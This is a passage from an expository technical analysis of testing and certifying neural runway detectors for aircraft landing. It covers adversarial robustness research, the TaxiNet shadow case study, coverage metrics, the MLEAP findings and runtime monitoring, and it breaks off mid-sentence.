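Every photograph has a vast number of nearly identical versions, and narrower intervals can't separate them, since they all have the same pose. Checks on the image hardly help either, because the runway stays the same size in pixels and the average brightness can change by at most the few grey levels allowed for each pixel value.

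### Accuracy under attack

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, credit Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with the first demonstrations of adversarial examples, both in 2013. Many defences followed, but new attacks soon broke most of them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that a defence typically responds to specific attacks and gives little protection against others.

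*Adversarial training* has held up better. The developer generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a standard set of attacks may alter each one within a limit. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones.

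| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Best on the leaderboard (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | Best on the leaderboard (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The attacks succeeded against the ordinary network on every photograph it had classified correctly. If an ordinary runway detector behaved the same way, almost no pose cell would be homogeneous, because every image the detector got right would have a nearly identical neighbour that it got wrong.

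As Bunzel notes, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Better results exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a model on images and text from the web, and it beat the previous best models of that kind on ImageNet by about 20%.

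Training for robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared were on average 8.5 points less accurate on such images than the same architectures with ordinary training. A landing system trained for robustness could therefore make more errors on every flight, while the protection would help only on the few flights, if any, that somebody attacks.

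Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack may succeed where the standard ones failed. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scored 75.28% until another attack reduced it to 73.10%. Some of the remaining errors may not be failures of the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the networks become. It estimates that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some alterations leave a picture that no longer matches its original label.

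### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Some researchers have asked whether any model could avoid such errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify each point by the sphere it is on.

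"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million random points to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million further random points, so by the rule of three its error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. Yet a deliberate search found errors on the spheres at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The test points were drawn independently from exactly the right distribution, so the estimate of the failure rate was sound, but a failure rate doesn't measure how close the failures are to typical inputs.

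Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on that distance. If a model's accuracy on the inner sphere is p and the space has n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of one in a million, this number is 4.75. The distance is then at most 0.21 in 500 dimensions. In 6,220,800 dimensions, one for each value in a full-HD image, it is at most 0.002.

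The proof relies on *concentration of measure*, the tendency of nearly all of a high-dimensional space to lie close to any region that isn't too small. On a globe, the northern hemisphere and everything within a tenth of the Earth's radius of it, about 640 kilometres, cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same enlargement of a hemisphere covers at least 99.6%. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, hemispheres grow the least, so any other such region also comes within a tenth of a radius of nearly every point.

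### From spheres to images

Shafahi and colleagues applied the same idea to classifiers in general. Suppose the images that a classifier labels "runway" take up at most half of the space. The remaining images take up at least half, so nearly every point is close to one of them, including nearly every point labelled "runway". For images with values from 0 to 1, they proved that a random image from such a class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

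1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, compared with spreading it evenly over all of pixel space.

The result is only useful if U isn't too large. Suppose a class of 224 by 224 pixel images, each with 150,528 values, uses just half of the range of each value, evenly and independently. U is then 2^150,528, and the formula gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds about 129. This is equivalent to changing every value by 85 grey levels, which is a large change. Real photographs are far more concentrated because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the theorem guarantees even less for them.

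Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that U may be infinite if images lie on a thin surface in pixel space. They suggest adding a little random noise to give the surface some volume, but that volume is still tiny, so U stays enormous. Related theorems have similar limits. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes earlier results that measure regions by a uniform distribution over a sphere, ball or cube. Runway images are far from uniformly distributed over any of these shapes.

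The definition of an adversarial input is also a problem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates theorems about a change in the model's answer from theorems about a region where the answer is wrong. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is about changes, so by its definition even a perfect detector has adversarial inputs wherever haze makes "runway" and "no runway" images nearly identical. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem counts only errors, but it applies only to the spheres they studied.

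Even on the spheres, the errors were avoidable. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, better suited to the task, on 50 million points, it learned a perfect solution. With only a million training points, the same network still classified 20 million random test points correctly, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial inputs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the spheres under-sampled.

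The team also checked how far their limit might apply to MNIST's handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors that close were therefore not inevitable at its error rate, and better training could have moved them farther away.

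High resolution alone does not make networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the permitted distance grows with the image. Networks trained on the 56-by-56-pixel digits were also much more robust than networks trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, which have almost as many pixel values. They attribute this difference to the greater variety of the photographs. Airport scenery is also varied, which suggests but does not prove that robustness will be hard to achieve on runway images.

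Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) links smoothness to model size. For a broad class of models, closely fitting N examples with noisy labels takes roughly N parameters, and fitting them smoothly in d dimensions takes roughly N × d. For LARD's 14,433 synthetic training images, with 19 million values per image, smooth fitting would take about 270 billion parameters. If the images vary in only about 30 ways, it would take about 430,000, which a small network has. The theorem also assumes that the data show concentration of measure, so applying it to real images raises much the same difficulty as applying the other results.

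### Attacks on runway detectors and drones

In most adversarial work on runway detectors, researchers alter image files rather than the physical scene. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) trains a detector on both clean and attacked LARD images. It lists three main difficulties for learned runway detectors: adversarial attacks, varying runway size, and the computation required.

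*VerifIoU* (2024) calculates the worst-case overlap between the predicted and true boxes for a small detector trained on LARD, where 1 is a perfect match. With a brightness change of 0.002, about half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed overlap fell to 0.34 at one point on an approach. That figure is a lower limit from a verifier, so the real overlap may never be that poor. The detector was unstable when the aircraft was too far away. The paper also considers a system with one stage to find the runway and another to compute its corners. If one stage tolerates white noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the other only 10⁻⁸, the whole system is guaranteed only up to 10⁻⁸.

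Experiments on drones come closer to a real attack. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a quadcopter landing on a moving vehicle. They altered the camera's view of the landing markers and falsified other sensor data to match. The attack degraded the drone's control, and could make its mission fail, without triggering the anomaly detector.

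A physical attack changes the scene itself, for example with a printed pattern called a patch. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes earlier work in which patches badly distorted a navigation system's estimate of distance travelled, in simulation and in real-world experiments. It also presents patches designed to let an attacker steer a camera-guided drone.

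An airliner on approach is harder to attack with an adversarial patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains that a patch seen from the air has to work over long distances, large changes of scale, different angles, and varying light and weather. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a panel 2 metres wide would span about 0.6 pixels at 3,000 metres and about 6 pixels at 280 metres, so an attacker would need a very large pattern or access to the camera's data.

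Some defences that suit small aircraft or taxiing don't transfer easily to landing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) considers adversarial training too demanding for small drones, but that limit may not apply to an airliner. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) tests a simulated Cessna that taxis by camera. It shrinks the images and gives each one the same average pixel value. Fixing the average also restricts what an adversarial image can look like. But shrinking loses more important detail on an approach. A runway that is 7 pixels wide from 6,000 metres in a 1,024-pixel image would be about 1.5 pixels wide in a 224-pixel one.

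### Why random disturbances seldom find these errors

A developer could reply that adversarial inputs are a security matter. An attacker searches for the one harmful change among a huge number of harmless ones, whereas the changes caused by rain, glare and sensor noise aren't chosen to do harm. Many attacks also require knowledge of the network's internals.

*Off the Rails* (2026) supports this reply with an experiment on four driving models. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. The designed patches were less effective over the full set of drives, where one model's collision rate rose to at most 3.7%.

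*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares random and deliberate changes mathematically. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and the model fails on a share μ of the noisy copies. A typical noisy copy then lies within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of an error. This result avoids the main weakness of the earlier theorems, because it concerns noisy copies of a single image and needs no assumption about how real images are distributed.

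Noise of 5 grey levels, or 0.0196, typically moves a full-HD image a distance of about 49. If the model fails on one noisy copy in 1,000, a typical copy is within 0.06 of an error. If it fails on only one in a billion, the distance is still at most 0.12, so a failure rate a million times lower may only double the distance to an error.

This supports the developer's reply. Any model that sometimes fails in noise also makes errors on images whose difference from the original is far too small to see, so finding one such error in a cell is very weak evidence that noise will often cause failures there. The developer has to test with noise to measure how often it does.

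### Fragile features

A critic can answer that adversarial inputs still reveal a flaw in what the network has learned. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) review several explanations for these inputs in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, including the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that networks rely on features that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. A runway detector might depend on a fine texture that one rendering program gives to asphalt. An attacker could remove that texture, but so could a new camera or a resurfaced runway. The detector that did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sets may have had this problem, although other differences between the programs could also explain its failures.

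Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial inputs exist because a network confidently accepts as members of a class a vast number of images that people would reject, so an ordinary photograph is likely to lie close to some that the network assigns to the wrong class. They generated images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated in how many directions those images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions tended to be more robust.

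Their result complicates the earlier point that nobody needs to test static because no camera produces it. How a network handles static may also affect how it handles a slightly altered photograph.

Adversarial training doesn't fully correct the features either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images to which two robust ImageNet networks gave conflicting labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks studied matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be about 50%, since exactly one of the two networks matches a person's choice on each image. It is more informative that no network did clearly better than the others, and that people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so the images were recognisable. Another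 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that deliberate and accidental failures have a common cause. According to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped against small attacks mainly because it reduced errors in random noise. So if a detector is vulnerable to attack, engineers have reason to look for accidental failures too, but they can't use its robust accuracy to work out how often those failures will occur in service.

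### Coverage when somebody chooses the images

Because adversarial inputs exist, passing a test in a cell doesn't show that a detector works on every image there. A failure rate estimated from random approaches can still be valid, as the network trained on spheres shows. But that estimate assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and an attacker violates this assumption by choosing images on which the model fails.

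Suppose a fraction *a* of approaches is attacked and the rest are like those in the test. The overall failure rate can then exceed the tested rate by up to *a*, if every attack succeeds. With a tested rate of one in a billion and one successful attack per 10 million approaches, attacks would cause about 99% of the failures. Neither pose coverage nor a random sample of flights without attacks can be used to estimate *a*, which depends on who wants to attack and what access they have.

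Cells can still help to organise the tests. EASA already asks for adversarial cases, and a developer could run the same attacks in every cell and record each cell's robust accuracy. For the small detector in *VerifIoU*, these results would probably have shown a weakness at long range that a count of covered cells would not.

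## Conditions that no declared parameter describes

An image can change while every operating parameter stays the same, even without an attack. The change then comes from an unmodelled factor, a part of e in x = g(p, e) that no operating parameter describes. A developer can fill every pose cell without knowing which values of these factors the images contain, so the whole data set might show dry grass, fresh paint and an empty taxiway.

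Developers know about some of these factors and leave them out because each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. Adding ten yes-or-no conditions, such as wet or dry asphalt, to LARD's 4,096 pose cells gives about 4.2 million cells. If a developer suspects that an omitted factor matters, they can at least vary it in a separate test and see whether the model's errors change.

Other factors don't occur to anyone until the model fails because of them, so nobody can plan a separate test for them. The developer has to find them by investigating unexplained failures, or collect images from real operations, where they occur naturally.

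The simulator can also add differences that no declared parameter describes, so a rendered image and a photograph may share every declared condition and still differ in the texture of the asphalt or the look of the rain. Rendering more images won't reveal a flaw that all of them share.

### A taxiing network and the aircraft's own shadow

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for failures in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Like the taxiing system that Katz and colleagues verified, TaxiNet uses a network to estimate the aircraft's position from a wing camera's images and a hand-written controller to steer. Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley a trained version without describing the training images, so the researchers did not know in advance where the gaps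 in the training data were.

The team used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches a range of conditions for failures, together with the X-Plane simulator. They varied six quantities:

- the starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- the starting offset, up to 8 metres either side of the centreline
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, out of six
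- the amount of rain, which was zero in two thirds of runs and between 25% and 100% in the rest

Each run simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. In more than 4,000 random runs, it met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the controller always met the requirement, so the network caused all the failures.

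Some of the failures were easy to explain. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings are hard to see.

At 2 pm, TaxiNet did much worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. The team then ran clear-sky tests that varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared.

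Shadow was not one of the six parameters. The search exposed the problem because the team varied time of day and cloud type, which largely determine whether the shadow is visible. A pairwise test set with hourly intervals would also have included a clear sky in mid-afternoon. But if the team had fixed the time at noon, they could have covered every combination of the other five parameters without producing an image of the afternoon shadow.

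The starting distance was likewise a proxy for the runway intersection, but only on that runway. A different runway may have nothing unusual at 1,450 metres, and if its heading is different, the shadow would cross the picture at different hours. The same cells can therefore contain different difficulties at another airport. Tests can also miss a difficulty if the intervals are wide. If the developer divides the 2,000 metres into four equal intervals, the difficult stretch takes up 30% of one of them, so a single random test in that interval would start outside the stretch 70% of the time.

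The team also deliberately left out one factor, a tyre mark on the runway, because varying its position and appearance had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. This is a reasonable way to deal with a known factor, although the effect might change if TaxiNet is retrained.

### What retraining fixed

The team next trained new versions of the network on images from the same six-parameter scenario. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same as for the original.

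| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The new training sets removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, even though nobody had labelled shadows or added a shadow parameter. Images from every hour and cloud type presumably contained enough different shadows for the network to learn to ignore them. This is good evidence for covering parameters in training, because covering the declared ones corrected a fault caused by an undeclared one.

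The evenly spread set may also support coverage. If the team ran about 4,000 simulations for each version, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, but the fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large for that. But the comparison seems to involve only one trained network of each kind, so luck in training may explain part of that fall.

Retraining helped less at the intersection. For the last version in the table, the team raised the share of training images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway near the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. This version also did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

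The team also took the network trained on random conditions and continued its training with 20% more images. Its success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the extra images were random, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Adding images to fill a known gap can therefore make a model worse overall, even though it cannot lower the coverage figure.

Fremont and colleagues stress that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

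### Simulated images and real ones

All of these results come from a simulator. The team started the rain at 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below roughly that level. A less careful developer might have divided the range into four equal intervals and filled the lowest one with images labelled as light rain. Most of those images would show no rain, but the interval would still count as covered.

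Simple image editing has similar problems. The tool DeepTest creates test images by changing the contrast, scale or sharpness of existing ones. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) reports that these images were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems.

In LARD 2.0, the detector trained on X-Plane images did poorly on the other four image sets, which shows that the choice of simulator can matter a great deal. But comparing simulators doesn't show how much any simulator's images differ from those of a real camera.

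A developer could check this more directly with pairs of images. LARD 2.0's generator accepts recorded flight paths, so the developer could film a real approach, render the same poses, and run the model on both versions. Let b be the share of pairs in which the model fails only on the real image, and c the share in which it fails only on the rendered one. Then

real failure rate − simulated failure rate = b − c.

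Suppose the developer takes one pair of real and rendered images from each of 1,000 landings, and the model fails only on the real image in 30 pairs and only on the rendered image in 5. The real failure rate in this sample is 2.5 percentage points higher than the simulated one. The developer should also look at the rates of real-only and rendered-only failures separately. If both were 3%, the overall failure rates would be equal, but many of the failures would occur on different approaches. Engineers who studied only the simulated failures would miss those that occurred only on real images.

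Paired tests work only for conditions that occur on recorded flights. Developers need simulators most for rare conditions, such as a steep bank close to the ground, but these have the fewest recordings for comparison.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody can list the conditions that nobody has thought of, but it is possible to estimate how often new kinds of condition will appear. The method is called *Good-Turing estimation*, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a developer records N randomly chosen approaches and sorts them into kinds, such as "low sun on wet asphalt" or "snow along the runway edge". If N₁ of these kinds occur exactly once, the chance that the next approach is of a new kind is about

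N₁/N.

If 25 kinds of approach were each seen once in 5,000 approaches, the chance that the next approach is of a kind missing from the sample is 25/5,000, or 0.5%. An airline that flies 1,000 approaches a day would expect about five such approaches the next day.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 5,000 approaches at random and treating it as the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 4,999 only if that kind is one of the 25 that occurred once, which has a chance of 25 in 5,000. We can also derive the result from the probabilities. If kind k has probability pₖ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N approaches is the sum over all kinds of N · pₖ · (1 − pₖ)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives the sum of pₖ · (1 − pₖ)^(N−1), which is the expected chance of meeting a new kind after N − 1 approaches.

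The estimate has a margin of error. If ten other kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.24% to 0.76%. The approaches must also be a random sample of future operations, since 5,000 summer landings provide little evidence about landings in snow.

A new kind of condition may not cause a failure. But if the model failed on every new kind, its overall failure rate would be up to about 0.5 percentage points higher than its rate on familiar kinds, which is a lot by aviation standards. Even if only one kind had been seen exactly once, the developer would need a million approaches to bring the estimated chance of meeting a new kind down to one in a million.

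The larger difficulty is that Good-Turing estimation counts only the kinds that the labeller can recognise and chooses to distinguish. A labeller who calls every image "an approach" gets an estimate of zero, because no kind occurs exactly once, while one who treats every image as a separate kind gets 100%, because every kind does. In the taxiing study, sorting the runs by hour and cloud type would have given 12 × 6 = 72 kinds. Each would have appeared dozens of times in 4,000 runs, so the estimate would have been zero. Yet the runway intersection could appear in any of the 72 kinds, and the labels would not have recorded it.

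### Neuron coverage

One reply is to measure coverage over the features a neural network learns, so that people don't have to name the factors. A network computes many features from each image, and some of them may respond to a shadow or a crossing runway even if no one declared it. Coverage of these features might then include some of the undeclared variation.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, *neuron coverage*. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines its inputs into one output number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues compared it with code coverage on 15 networks, using ten random inputs for each. The ten inputs always ran 100% of the code, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. For three networks that steer a car, it was between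 2.5% and 3.9%.

Some evidence suggests that neurons respond to what an image shows. In a network that recognises digits, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

However, a few images can be enough for full neuron coverage. DeepXplore also alters images to activate more neurons and to make similar networks disagree. Starting from 12 driving images, it reached 100% coverage in about 10 to 12 seconds. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage. Altered versions of 12 road scenes can contain little of the scenery a car will meet, so full neuron coverage can't show that a test set includes the important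 unmodelled factors.

Measured neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold the tester chooses. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

Their main experiment tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. With eight networks for digits, small photographs and driving scenes, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images. They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three qualities:

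| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the model's answers are spread | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher neuron coverage usually did not lead to better tests, and it often came with less natural images. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude only that maximising neuron coverage may harm other qualities, not that the measure is useless. The defects in their study were successful attacks, so the study doesn't directly show whether neuron coverage would reveal a natural problem such as the shadow in TaxiNet's images.

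*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why earlier studies had found more encouraging results. Structural coverage criteria divide a network's activity into many small regions. Adversarial examples are spread throughout these regions, while natural images occupy very few. Earlier studies credited high coverage with finding faults, but those faults were more likely found by deliberately searching for adversarial examples.

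### Newer measures of network activity

Neuron coverage still has supporters. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) relies on the analogy with ordinary programs, where running more statements raises the chance of finding a fault. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to improve on the simple threshold with Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

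Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC lacks some basic properties of a coverage measure. If two test images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the images. In this example, it is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last.

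Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of several networks, and the lowest NLC score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case, so NLC mostly describes that layer, although it is meant to describe the whole network. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when testing is complete.

Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage is different from the ability to find faults. They made 101 faulty versions of a network that classifies small photographs. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faults, and slightly altered versions of those images, which the original network still classified in the same way, exposed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed instead that such altered images make a clearly weaker test.

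### Coverage in a compressed space

Coverage can be measured independently of the network under test. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a separate network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes each number towards a standard normal distribution and encourages the numbers to vary independently.

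In one demonstration, an autoencoder compressed 64-by-64-pixel images of a simple white shape on a black background from 4,096 pixel values to six numbers. Five of the numbers corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, although the autoencoder was trained without labels for these features. The sixth carried almost no information.

To measure coverage, the team first discards out-of-distribution inputs. It then divides each remaining number's range into ten equally probable intervals and counts the three-way combinations that appear in the test set. The total excludes combinations that would be extremely rare under the assumed normal distribution.

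Covering only combinations of a few features makes large spaces manageable. If 30 numbers described every runway image and each were divided into 10 ranges, filling every cell would take at least 10³⁰ images, as the earlier discussion of intrinsic dimension showed. Three-way coverage involves at most 4,060 × 1,000 combinations, or about 4 million. Each image covers 4,060 of them, so in principle about 1,000 images could be enough. But such a test set may miss failures that occur only when four or more features coincide.

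Dola and colleagues report that their measure rises with the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set and responds more to changes in the tests than neuron coverage does. Their experiments used digits, clothing and other everyday images. Dola's later thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, describes a method that generates test inputs until this kind of coverage reaches 100%.

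The autoencoder learns its features from the training images, which is the method's main weakness for unmodelled factors. If a developer had photographed the runway only at noon, the autoencoder would be unlikely to learn a feature for the afternoon shadow. An image with the shadow might then count as out-of-distribution, and the method would discard it before measuring coverage. The developer could report full coverage of the learned features even though the training and test images had the same gap. The discarded images could still be useful if someone looked through them, and the same kind of out-of-distribution detector can raise an alarm in flight.

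The autoencoder may also lose details that matter for landing. A runway seen from 6,000 metres covers about 320 of the 2.1 million pixels in a full-HD image, or 0.015%. Leaving out the runway would hardly affect reconstruction quality, so the compressed numbers may describe the clouds and fields much better than the runway.

The learned features are also hard to interpret. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), which proposed a similar measure, notes that developers can't control which human-understandable feature each number will represent. They therefore can't tell from an empty combination what to photograph next, although the decoder can generate an example. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that the number of features is also a setting, so the tester still has to choose how many dimensions the coverage space has.

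Full coverage can also leave rare conditions untested. With ten intervals of equal probability, the outermost interval on each side begins only 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. If one of the numbers measured the strength of a shadow, a fairly strong shadow and an extreme one would fall in the same interval, and either would cover it.

### Diversity of the test images

Instead of counting covered regions, a developer can measure how different the test images are from one another. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared several such measures with neuron coverage. They used a network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into a list of features, and arranged the lists as the rows of a matrix V. *Geometric diversity* is the determinant

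G = det(V · Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. This is the squared volume of the shape that the feature lists span. If two lists have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, G equals sin²θ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are at right angles.

The team also counted faults differently from most earlier studies. A model may misclassify many similar images for the same reason, so they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. They drew 60 test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 natural images, and checked whether the more diverse sets contained more faults.

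The rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 in four of the five networks. Basic neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation in only 2 of 20 comparisons on the same networks, and chance alone would produce about one. This study used natural images instead of attacks, so it fills part of the gap that Harel-Canada and colleagues left.

Still, a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking of test sets by faults, and 0.25 accounts for about 6%. Diversity can help a developer choose between two test sets, but it doesn't show when a set is complete. It is zero if any two images in the set have identical features, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates first. The number of images also can't exceed the number of features.

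Because the features come from a network other than the one under test, they may preserve a difference that a runway detector ignores, such as that between a runway and a taxiway. However, nobody chose the features with runways in mind.

### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis to run a broader trial of methods for completeness and representativeness. The results were published in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project. The consortium's conclusions don't commit the agency.

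The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: inspecting photographs of aircraft for damage such as dents and lightning strikes, transcribing air traffic control speech, and helping drones avoid collisions with other aircraft. The methods gave some results for images and tables of numbers, but nothing helpful for speech.

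No method measured completeness directly. None of those tested isolated even a subset of the influencing factors, whereas an ideal method would isolate them one at a time. The consortium concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need rigorous analysis by experts. This conclusion covers all the data the consortium tried, not only the aircraft-damage images. The consortium still called the results encouraging and rejected few of the methods, because using several together can help experts organise an assessment.

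The consortium recommends using both the ODD and the trained model to judge whether data are complete. The ODD specifies what to collect before training, and the model's behaviour afterwards can show what is missing. The taxiing study followed much the same pattern: the team used six declared parameters to decide what to simulate, and unexplained afternoon failures then led them to the shadow, which they recognised only by looking at the pictures.

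## Runtime monitoring of the vision model

The engineers in the taxiing study learned about the shadow only because the simulated aircraft had gone off course. In service, finding out at that point would be too late. But a developer could argue that tests need not cover every image if the system can detect in flight that it is operating outside the tested conditions. A *runtime monitor* is a function that checks a model's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a fallback. On an approach, the fallback might be for the pilot to take over visually or fly a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away, usually to try again.

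With a monitor, the developer has to show that the model is right only on the images in a cell that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejected every image would meet this requirement but make the system useless. The argument therefore depends on both the share of the model's errors that the monitor misses and the share of good images that it rejects. The monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work.

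### What a monitor can check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors for vision-based landing by what they check:

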